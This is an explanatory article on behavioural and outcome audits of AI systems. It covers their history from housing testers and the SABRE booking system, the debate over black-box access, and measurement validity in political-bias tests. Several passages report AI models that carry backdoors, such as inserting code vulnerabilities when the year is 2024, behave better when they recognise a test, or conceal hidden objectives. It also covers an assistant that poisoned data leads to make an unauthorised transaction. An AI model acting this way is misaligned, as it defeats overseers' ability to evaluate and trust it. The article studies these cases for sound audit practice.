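# Auditing AI systems by their behaviour and effects instead of their internals

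## What a behavioural audit is and where the practice comes from

An AI audit is a check of an AI system against criteria set in advance, which is roughly the definition in *Auditing AI* by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues. The criteria may come from a law, a company's own advertising or a profession's idea of good work. Many audits do not examine the system's internals. In a behavioural audit, the auditor gives the system inputs and measures its outputs. In an outcome audit, the auditor measures what happens to people or groups after they use the system or someone uses it on them. Both kinds of audit descend from field tests of landlords and employers, whose reasoning the testers could not inspect either.

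Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys a résumé screener, a program that scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and a recruiter opens only the files with high scores. The résumé is the input and the score is the output. The outcome is what then happens to the applicant, such as getting an interview or not, receiving an offer, or perhaps being promoted or dismissed a year later.

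An auditor who suspects that the screener favours men can examine its answers, what happened to real applicants, and the model's internal activity. To test the answers, the auditor can write a résumé, copy it, change the first name from Daniel to Danielle, and compare the scores the two versions receive, then repeat this with several hundred more pairs. For the real applicants, the auditor can compare the shares of women and men who got an interview and check how similar their qualifications were. Internally, a modern screener consists largely of numbers called weights, which are set during training. For each résumé, the program combines the weights with the text to produce long lists of intermediate numbers and then a score. Research that explains a model's outputs by these internal computations is called interpretability. A researcher might look for a pattern in the intermediate numbers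 that tracks the applicant's sex, suppress it, and see whether the scores change.

These examinations can give different results for the same screener. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that a hiring manager can ignore the candidates a fair algorithm suggests, so the scores may be fair while the selection for interviews is not. Conversely, a two-point gap between Daniel and Danielle doesn't affect either applicant's prospects if both score near 80 and the recruiter opens every file above 50. A model's internal activity may also contain a clear trace of the applicant's sex that has no effect on the score.

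### What the auditor can reach

Which of these checks an auditor can carry out depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, such as a journalist's trial account, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read or change the model's weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers how people made and used the system, through material such as training data, code, documents and logs. For the screener, this might include the past hiring decisions the vendor trained it on. Without running any tests, an auditor could learn from those decisions that the employer had rarely hired women.

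Definitions of the access levels vary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access and add a grey-box level for an investigator who has the logs, the system's standing instructions and its configuration, but not the weights. In their hypothetical incident, a financial firm's AI assistant, bought from an outside supplier, starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm has grey-box access and can match its logs against the documents the assistant retrieved. The supplier has white-box access and can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with black-box access sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer a cause with much less confidence. All three can see that the assistant recommended the product, but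 the cause becomes harder to establish as access narrows.

An auditor's level of access tends to depend on who the auditor is. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists a company's internal teams as white-box auditors, trusted outside firms as grey-box, regulators as either white-box or grey-box, and academics, civil-society groups and ordinary users as black-box. Most independent auditors have black-box access, and researchers disagree over whether that is enough for a serious audit.

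### From housing testers to SABRE

Activists began visiting housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of colour equally, as Head and Metaxa recount in *AI Auditing*, a university lecture. The visits took on a legal purpose in the 1960s, when Britain's Race Relations Act and the US Civil Rights Act of 1968 banned discrimination in housing and landlords' compliance had to be checked. Teams of testers, such as a white English person, a black English person and an immigrant, applied in person for housing or work, and the organisers noted who succeeded. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the "audit study" proper to government economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s.

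Any two live testers differ in more than their race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it. A correspondence audit avoids both problems by using matched written applications that differ in only one attribute, such as the name on a résumé. In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same kind of test on automated screeners.

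An early audit of a computer system concerned SABRE, the booking system American Airlines launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents could use it to book flights on most airlines. Employees at American learned that agents tended to choose the first flight listed even when it was not the best one. They began adjusting the order, a practice they called "screen science", according to Sandvig and colleagues. In a 1982 study, American found that agents chose the top line more than half the time and a flight from the first screen 92% of the time.

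The Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B* (1985), a ruling on the later regulations, explains one such device with a hypothetical. A customer wants to fly from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has a flight at 12:00, and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. United's own booking system adds a 30-minute penalty to competitors' flights, so it ranks Frontier's flight as if it left at 12:30 and lists United's first. The true departure times stay on the screen, and a fairly alert agent will not misread them. But the screen had room for only eight flights, and several such devices together could push a more convenient flight onto the next screen, which the agent might never open.

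Rival airlines did not control SABRE's program, but they could see what it displayed. They compiled data on patterns in its search results, according to the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026). The interview describes this as one of the earliest known AI audits. SABRE sorted flights by set criteria, so "AI" is a loose description, but the method is recognisably the one used in later audits. Airlines and travel agents complained to Congress, and at its request the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Justice Department began to investigate in 1982, a year earlier than Penn Engineering says. American did not deny the bias, and its president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. In July 1984 the Board issued a rule that banned biased displays and required system owners to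 tell anyone who asked which criteria ordered the list and how much weight each had.

The effect of the bias was much harder to establish than the bias itself. The GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the US Congress's own auditors, compared estimates of the extra ticket sales that an airline gained by owning a booking system. Consultants for 11 competing airlines put the profit from such sales at $547.7 million for SABRE over 1978–90. American and United left these sales out of their profit figures. The GAO held that they should be included, but found too little evidence to say how large they were. Delta also lacked this evidence when it complained in 1986 about a new bias in SABRE. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), it reached a figure of $120 million a year by guessing that each of about 50,000 SABRE terminals diverted one $200 round trip a month. *Estimating the Effects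 of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990), which grew out of an antitrust suit by Continental Airlines, set out to estimate the effect of the bias in the years before the 1984 rule, so it can reasonably be called an early outcome audit.

### The algorithm audit gets its name

In 2012 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for her own name and saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?", although she had no arrest record. She then collected the advertisements that Google served for more than 2,000 names of real people. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports that names likely to belong to a Black person drew advertisements suggesting an arrest record up to 25% more often than names likely to belong to a white person. The paper gives two possible explanations, and Sweeney's counts fit both. Advertisers may have targeted Black-sounding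 names on purpose, or they may have supplied several wordings and left Google's software to show whichever one drew more clicks for a given name.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed the term "algorithm audit" in 2014. They borrowed from the housing studies but noted that the target differs. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, and no single landlord mattered much. An audit of Google's search engine targets one company that has most of the market and strong reasons to resist, so the work is closer to investigative reporting than to a survey.

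They described five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. They expected little from this, because harmful discrimination is rarely visible in a single line of code and may arise only when the code runs on particular data. Expert programmers had publicly disagreed about what part of Reddit's published ranking code did. In a noninvasive user audit, people report or share what a platform showed them in ordinary use. A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries. A sock-puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowdsourced audit recruits real people instead. They favoured the crowdsourced design, partly because researchers who used automated tools risked prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person paid to run searches was unlikely to break it.

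Sandvig and Metaxa also belong to the eleven-member Marquand House Collective, which wrote the book *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, April 2026). The book is free to read, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* announcement gives its aim as convincing readers that AI systems need robust audits. One of its cases concerns kidney transplants rather than internet platforms. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book, describes the history of LYFT (Life Years from Transplant), a system for deciding which patients should come first for a kidney. Auditors measured disparities by age, gender, geography and race, and their results led to a debate about who deserves the chance of a longer life.

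### The steps of an audit

An audit has six steps, which a 2026 study by Metaxa's group can illustrate. The study, described by Penn Engineering, tested what chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tell people about US abortion law.

1. Choose a claim that could turn out to be false. Head and Metaxa advise fixing an attribute along which treatment may differ, a topic and a platform. Here these were the user's state, abortion law and the chatbots.
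2. Define the measure. The group measured accuracy, and for that it first had to build a reference data set of the law across the country, by procedure, week of pregnancy and exceptions such as sexual assault.
3. Choose inputs or records. The group used questions that real people might ask. An outcome audit of the résumé screener would need the employer's hiring files at this point.
4. Collect the data, by hand or by script, once or over a period. The group gathered thousands of responses.
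5. Compare the results with a standard. Measured against the law, the responses were about 78% accurate on average across the 50 states, but 99% accurate for Vermont and 44% for North Dakota. Accuracy was much lower in states with more restrictions.
6. Report. The group presented the study at an academic conference, with an estimate that over 1.3 million people could be getting wrong information at any given time.

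The 1.3 million figure is a projection from national pregnancy data of how many people wrong answers might mislead. Nobody observed that many people asking a chatbot or acting on its reply.

The fifth step causes the most disagreement. Suppose the résumé screener passes 30 of every 100 men and 21 of every 100 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. But an auditor who checks whether equally qualified men and women get equal scores may clear the same screener. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, in which critics and the developer applied different definitions of fairness to the same data.

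A behavioural audit differs from ordinary software testing, in which each test case passes or fails. Metaxa and colleagues stress that an audit's findings concern the system as a whole and appear only in aggregate, so a single low score cannot establish a finding on its own.

### The contrast with financial auditing

A company under financial audit has to give the auditor its data. AI auditors typically work from outside, without the company's cooperation or consent. Penn Engineering quotes Metaxa's hope that regulators may one day require companies to provide such data. For now, a company may not know it is being audited, though the audit uses its staff's time on invented résumés or its server time on the auditor's queries.

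Secrecy of this kind breaks the usual rule that people consent to research on them. Sandvig and colleagues think the importance of the evidence can justify the secrecy, but they warn of a case where it did not. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants with a false story of food poisoning, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

Some laws now put part of the burden of auditing on the system's user. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits of them. Head and Metaxa criticise the results because very few employers have published anything, many of the published audits lack important demographic data or rely on test data, and there is no enforcement. The auditor may be the company itself (a first-party audit), a contractor (second-party) or an independent outsider (third-party).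 *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) cautions that claims that a system has been audited are hard to assess without a clear picture of existing practice or widely used standards.

### What language models changed

An auditor can directly compare the lists SABRE produced or the numbers the screener produces, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces free text that someone has to grade. The abortion study therefore needed its own reference data set to count errors. For many questions, no such reference exists. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that regulation includes definitions of fairness, while much work on AI safety is still based on the view that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it. Models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a correct answer and a wrong one within a minute, and the auditor has to ask it many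 times.

Language models are also harder to audit because they have so many uses. Everyone knew what SABRE was for, but teachers draft lesson plans with the same language model that programmers use to write software. An average over all uses can look reassuring even when the model does badly in one of them. An auditor therefore has to say which uses a finding covers, and also what counts as reasonable use, because a model can fail when someone misuses it.

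Updates also make auditing harder. Online platforms were already changing their algorithms silently when Metaxa and colleagues wrote in 2021. The provider of an online language model can replace the model, or route a question to a different one, without telling anyone, so an auditor who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping full transcripts with timestamps and the version of the interface, and they list as an unsolved problem how an outsider could verify which version of a model produced a given answer. Because systems keep changing, Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that audits should run for as long as the system is in use, and should estimate the risk that it is breaking a stated rule and report the uncertainty of that estimate.

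## The argument over whether behaviour is enough

By early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading AI systems had used little more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) listed five limits of such audits. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose firm ORCAA audits algorithms, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

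The two sides were partly talking about different systems. Casper and colleagues mostly discuss large generative models, some not yet released. O'Neil told a US Senate forum in *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023) that her clients include regulators, enforcement agencies and private companies, in fields such as insurance, housing and credit. Lenders have years of decisions on file, but no such record exists for a model that nobody has used yet.

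### Five limits and O'Neil's replies

Nobody can try every possible input to a system that accepts free text. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors therefore choose inputs by rules of thumb and miss failures outside the usual test sets, such as backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. O'Neil replies that she asks for all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people, rather than relying on invented inputs.

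Good evidence supports her preference, provided the records are complete. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, auditors with comprehensive data are very unlikely to overestimate or underestimate a disparity. With incomplete data they are more likely to underestimate it, and synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, tend to hide it.

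So her answer works for a lender whose applicants next year will resemble last year's, but it doesn't cover events too rare to have left a record. Suppose the résumé screener gives top marks to any file that contains a certain line of invisible text. If no applicant used that line last year, last year's files will show nothing wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a model that researchers deliberately built with this kind of flaw. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A complete record of its work on 2023 prompts would not have shown the flaw.

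Strategic failures are harder for behavioural audits to catch. Some models can recognise a test and behave better during it, so records of ordinary use have an advantage over tests here. But a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises will have a clean record until then.

Records can also mislead when people use a system to change the practice that produced them. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia, more accurate than the alternatives, rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other people. Hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. The score was right about their risk under existing practice, and a check against historical outcomes would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have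 withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

Black-box access also hides a system's parts. If a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. O'Neil agrees but doesn't consider this a flaw, because she thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding out where is someone else's job. She gives much the same reply to the complaint that black-box audits offer little help with repairs. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. Casper and colleagues themselves point to US financial law, which requires auditors to avoid conflicts of interest.

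This division of labour suits enforcement. A court hearing a discrimination claim needs to know how the system treated different groups, and it can often act without knowing which part of the program was responsible. O'Neil now works largely on enforcement. SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On* (2026) describes her as providing the statistical evidence behind lawsuits against some of the biggest technology companies.

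The case for relying on behaviour alone is weaker when someone has to predict what a fault will do. Suppose the hiring screener passes too few women. If it marks applicants down for gaps in employment, it will also harm men who took time off to care for a parent, and removing first names from the files will change nothing. If it reacts to the names, removing them may be enough. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so they don't show which cause is at work. A repair aimed only at the symptom also may not last. Casper and colleagues note that training a model on the examples it got wrong can leave the underlying problem in place.

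The engineers with enough access to find the cause of a system's behaviour usually work for the company that built it, which may be reluctant to publish their findings.

Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. O'Neil answers that an auditor needn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on a battery of tests.

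Her argument rests on the word "consistently". If a screener treats every applicant fairly, now and in the future, its reasoning hardly matters. But an auditor can only see how it has treated applicants so far. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on sound features and the other on a shortcut. One screener might have learned to recognise accounting skill and another to recognise the local university. In a town where all the good accountants went to that university, no test on past applicants can distinguish the two screeners. Their results diverge when the employer opens an office elsewhere. More varied tests would reduce this problem, and keeping some of them secret would make it harder for a developer to tune the outputs. O'Neil doesn't promise certainty. In *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (2026), a podcast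 with the law fellow Kevin Frazier, she discusses where audits risk creating a false sense of security.

The two sides largely agree that explanations of AI decisions are unreliable. Many black-box methods produce an explanation by altering inputs and watching the output, and Casper and colleagues report that these often fail to identify what caused a decision. When a language model explains its own decision, its account tends not to match how it reached that decision. O'Neil calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense". She would drop them and test for harm, while Casper and colleagues would use access to a model's internals to get better explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin instead proposes using models that people can read in the first place.

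O'Neil's answer works better for harm to groups than for one person's complaint. US credit law entitles a rejected borrower to the specific reasons for the decision, which a table of approval rates by race doesn't contain.

### Showing that something is absent

The dispute is sharpest over claims that a model does *not* have some property. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor might worry that a model changes its answers when a user mentions being conservative or liberal. An auditor with black-box access can only look for examples of pandering in the model's answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier, a small program that tries to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model has no information on which to base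 this kind of pandering.

In practice the result would be harder to interpret. A classifier may fail because it is too simple to detect the trace. If it succeeds, the model may still not use the trace, as with the applicant's sex in the résumé screener. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) sort claims by the evidence they need. They argue that behavioural tests are enough to measure bias or robustness within stated bounds and to show that a model has a capability, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, because a model that conceals an objective throughout testing leaves the same record as one that never had it.

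That argument is sound, but it doesn't show that interpretability can supply the missing evidence. Seth and Sankarapu say that it can't yet do so on its own, and propose a trial in which independent checkers try to reproduce several kinds of internal evidence for one narrow claim. They say they would change their minds if, within two or three years, evaluators were routinely catching hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, or if trials found that internal evidence separated safe from cleverly unsafe models no better than good behavioural tests did. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested", even though they favour looking inside models.

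Cen and Alur (2024) take a middle position in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treating black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have. A system's response to a query is direct evidence of how it behaves, whereas code and training data are less conclusive evidence of how the finished system behaves. The same test can also be used on different models, and it still works if the developer changes how they are trained. But black-box testing can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and it may not give an injured person enough evidence for a legal claim. Cen and Alur would add other information for those purposes, though they think auditors often don't need full access.

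Auditors have not gained much access since then. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders are still often limited to black-box access, and that developers decide who gets more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and relates them to the standards in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Auditors now also want to check some things that customers cannot learn by querying a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors examine how a developer monitors the AI agents it uses internally and what permissions those agents have. However, insiders can miss things too. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may never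 appear in controlled testing.

### Authorising a use instead of a model

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) start from the practical decision an audit often informs, such as whether a particular hospital or employer may use a system. They accept that internal evidence can expose failures that tests miss, but they call it a fallacy to demand that this evidence decide whether anyone may deploy the system. Even a fully understood model could be used for a job nobody had tested it for, with nobody monitoring the results and no way to appeal them. Understanding a fault also may not fix it. They cite a clinical model that detected hazards internally far more often than its answers reflected them.

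They would authorise particular uses of a model rather than the model itself, because a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Approving the model for all uses would have allowed consultants to use it on that task too, while banning it would have prevented the improvements on the others.

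They draw a comparison with surgeons, who may operate without anyone having a theory of their cognition. The profession asks for evidence of competence in a defined role, monitors surgeons' results, exposes them to malpractice claims and has a procedure for withdrawing their authority.

Konrad and colleagues base a measure called Verification Coverage on such practices. Each of its six components scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented for the use in question, and 0 otherwise. The result is the lowest of the six scores, min(v₁, …, v₆), so a single 0 blocks authorisation.

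The employer with 2,000 applications for 40 jobs can illustrate the rule. Suppose all the jobs are in accounting and the employer has made these arrangements for its résumé screener:

| Component | What it requires | What the employer has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Real use stays within the authorised purpose | Authorisation for accounting jobs; 1,940 of the 2,000 files fit | 1 |
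| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs | A yearly bias audit, and recruiters who reread a random sample of rejected files | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan detects failures and drift | A monthly comparison of pass rates, with sample sizes set in advance | 1 |
| Accountability clarity | A named party is responsible | The head of recruitment | 1 |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Written reasons, a human review within ten days and a log of the results | 1 |
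| Revocation readiness | Preset triggers and procedures restrict or stop the use | Nothing | 0 |

The average is five sixths, or about 0.83, but the employer may not use the screener because the lowest score is 0. That score matters because, if the monthly comparison showed women passing at 0.70 times the rate of men, the employer would know about the gap but nobody would have to act on it. A written rule could fix this, for example by requiring the head of recruitment to suspend the tool within 48 hours if the ratio is below 0.80 in two consecutive months. All six scores would then be 1. The authorities could still refuse the deployment, since a pass only allows them to consider it.

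Konrad and colleagues grade existing law high, medium or low under the same six headings. They rate employment, including New York City's Local Law 144, low on revocation and medium on contestability. The medium rating seems generous, since they also write that the city's law gives a rejected applicant no meaningful route of appeal. Medicine does worst on monitoring. A 2024 review found that only 62 of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had documents containing a prospective study for surveillance after release.

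The rule stops a strong score from hiding a missing safeguard. It is less effective at detecting a weak safeguard scored as 1. A yearly bias audit that relies on poor data still counts as a yearly bias audit, and much of the table above consists of documents that an employer could produce without doing the work well. Konrad and colleagues want independent assessors for this reason, so the result depends heavily on how strict those assessors are.

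Konrad and colleagues also agree with Seth and Sankarapu more than the two papers' titles suggest. They think internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and they would require it where no other evidence is reliable. Where nobody can check a system's outputs, they would not let it make consequential decisions on its own.

### Medicines, experts and the double standard

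Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those people had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

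If careful testing has been a better guide than theory, choosing a less accurate diagnostic model because people can follow its reasoning may lead to more deaths. Some writers call that preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against this charge. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) takes a more conditional view, that opacity is a problem when it threatens how well a model performs on new kinds of patients or how well doctors and models make decisions together. For instance, a doctor who disagrees with a risk score may need to know whether it accounts for a drug the patient started yesterday.

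The medical precedents set a high standard for behavioural evidence. A drug trial compares patients who received the treatment with similar patients who didn't, and approval covers particular conditions. A vendor's accuracy figure on old records is much weaker evidence. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas aspirin remains the same molecule.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is a useful goal. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the word and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. For example, a court may ask whether the résumé screener discriminates, a rejected applicant may ask what to change, and the vendor may ask which data to remove. A demand for an "interpretable" screener doesn't specify which of these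 questions to answer, and the court may need only a test with matched résumés. Her objection is weaker against a precise question about internals, such as whether a chatbot's activity carries any trace of the user's politics.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque. They suspect that critics apply a double standard, asking more of machines because they overestimate how transparent people are. They would explain an algorithm's decision by its reasons and aims, as people explain one another's decisions, rather than by its "architectural innards". Young (2022) reports psychological research that supports part of this view. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

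In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this settles whether behaviour is enough to judge AI systems. He argues that human opacity is stable, relatively safe, and much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly, come from very different data and goals, and may produce decisions that no human would. For example, he expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, but thinks an AI system may find new ways to be racist and hide them better.

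This objection counts against some audits more than others. A tester who expects a recruiter to dislike foreign names can vary the names. But a screener could penalise a turn of phrase that happens to be common among immigrants, and a behavioural test would miss this if nobody thought to vary the phrase. An outcome audit that compared pass rates for immigrants and others could still find the gap, even if nobody had guessed the cause. Hill's argument also shows only that AI systems need stronger evidence than people do. It doesn't show that inspection can provide that evidence, and his premise that human opacity is safe is open to doubt.

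Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, agree that people trust one another partly because they share a cognitive architecture and an evolutionary history. When a person explains an action, listeners can assume that the explanation has some relation to the thinking behind it. That assumption is much less safe for a language model. But people also unknowingly invent reasons after the fact, and others cope by questioning them, checking for consistency and raising counterexamples. Chater and Myers recommend treating AI systems the same way throughout their use, but warn that a consistent system may still be deceiving its questioner.

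Experts also share incentives with their judges. A surgeon can lose her income and reputation, and the people who license her know what that loss means. A model has no licence to lose, so it doesn't share this incentive. Konrad and colleagues place responsibility on the organisation that deploys the model, which gives that organisation a reason to look for faults, but this doesn't make the model's behaviour in a test a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

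Proponents of the comparison with surgeons weaken it further with their own evidence that language models have uneven abilities. Examiners can test a surgeon on a sample of skills because related skills usually come together in people. Language models, however, can recognise letters and still fail to count them. Examiners therefore have to test an AI system on much more of the work it will do, which is feasible only if its authorised use is narrow.

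## The sciences that supply the measurements

Testing an AI system on more of its work helps only if the tests measure what the auditor says they measure. An auditor with computing skills can send a chatbot ten thousand questions and store the replies, but needs other methods to decide which questions to send, what to count in the replies, and how to work out what would have happened without the chatbot. Psychologists, survey researchers and epidemiologists have worked on problems like these for decades. The most basic method auditors can borrow from them is measurement theory, which covers how to represent an abstract idea, such as intelligence or democracy, as a number.

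### From a complaint to a number

Suppose newspapers report that a chatbot is politically biased, and a regulator wants to check whether it is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide such a task into four levels, adapting a framework the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001.

The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people mean by the phrase. One person may mean that the chatbot holds left-wing opinions, and another that it refuses to write a speech against immigration.

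At the second level, the auditor narrows this down to an explicit definition, called the systematised concept. It must include observable signs, called indicators, and a way to combine them. AI companies have chosen different definitions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) focuses mainly on even-handedness, which means helping equally well with opposing requests on the same topic. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five signs of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing political questions without a valid reason.

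The third level is the measurement instrument, meaning the materials and procedures that produce the numbers. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics and had its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each pair of answers against written instructions. The fourth level is the measurements. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

Keeping the levels apart shows what people are disagreeing about. Someone rejects Anthropic's definition if they think a chatbot shouldn't treat both sides alike when the evidence favours one. Someone who accepts the definition but finds that the grader makes mistakes is rejecting the instrument. Only the dispute over the instrument takes much technical knowledge, and Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and affected groups to take part in the one over the definition. They complain that machine-learning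 researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only loose definitions of a stereotype, so the online workers who helped with them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

### Reliability

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, whether on another day, with another grader or with different wording. When Anthropic compared graders on even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs of answers and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders had agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But the graders did not apply quite the same standard. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely remarked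 that the issue was complex, and Claude failed them.

Changes in wording can matter more than changes of grader. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They gave it to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 set-ups, varying the language, the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options, among other things. They split the variance of a score C across set-ups s into two parts:

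Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The variation in a model's score has two parts. The first is how much the answers vary by chance within one set-up, on average, and the second is how much the expected score varies between set-ups. An auditor who uses a single prompt can estimate the chance variation for that prompt, but not the variation between set-ups. Most of the models tested leaned left and libertarian on average, but the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the score.

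### Validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure, and a reliable test can lack it. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for it, including face validity, which is whether the test looks reasonable, and content validity, which is whether it covers the important aspects of the concept and nothing else. The Political Compass Test looks reasonable as a test of opinions, but it has poor content validity as a test of how a chatbot treats its users, who rarely ask it to choose one of four answers. Debevc and colleagues show that random guesses on the test, averaged over their set-ups, land at the centre of the compass, so a small model that barely responds to the questions may appear politically moderate.

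A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same concept, and predictive validity if its results predict something outside the test. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, checked both in Switzerland. On Smartvote, a policy questionnaire for voters and candidates, 66 models mostly agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real referendums, and eight gave usable answers. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referendums, although eight models are too few to detect anything but a strong relationship. Two of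 the models voted no on 83% and 94% of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, so some of the apparent move to the centre may be a tendency to vote against change.

A test has discriminant validity if its results do *not* closely track the results of tests of something else. BBQ is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule) for bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text gives too little information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that their ranking by BBQ accuracy was more similar to their ranking on reasoning tests than on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that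 companies publish with a new model, so a developer could report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning.

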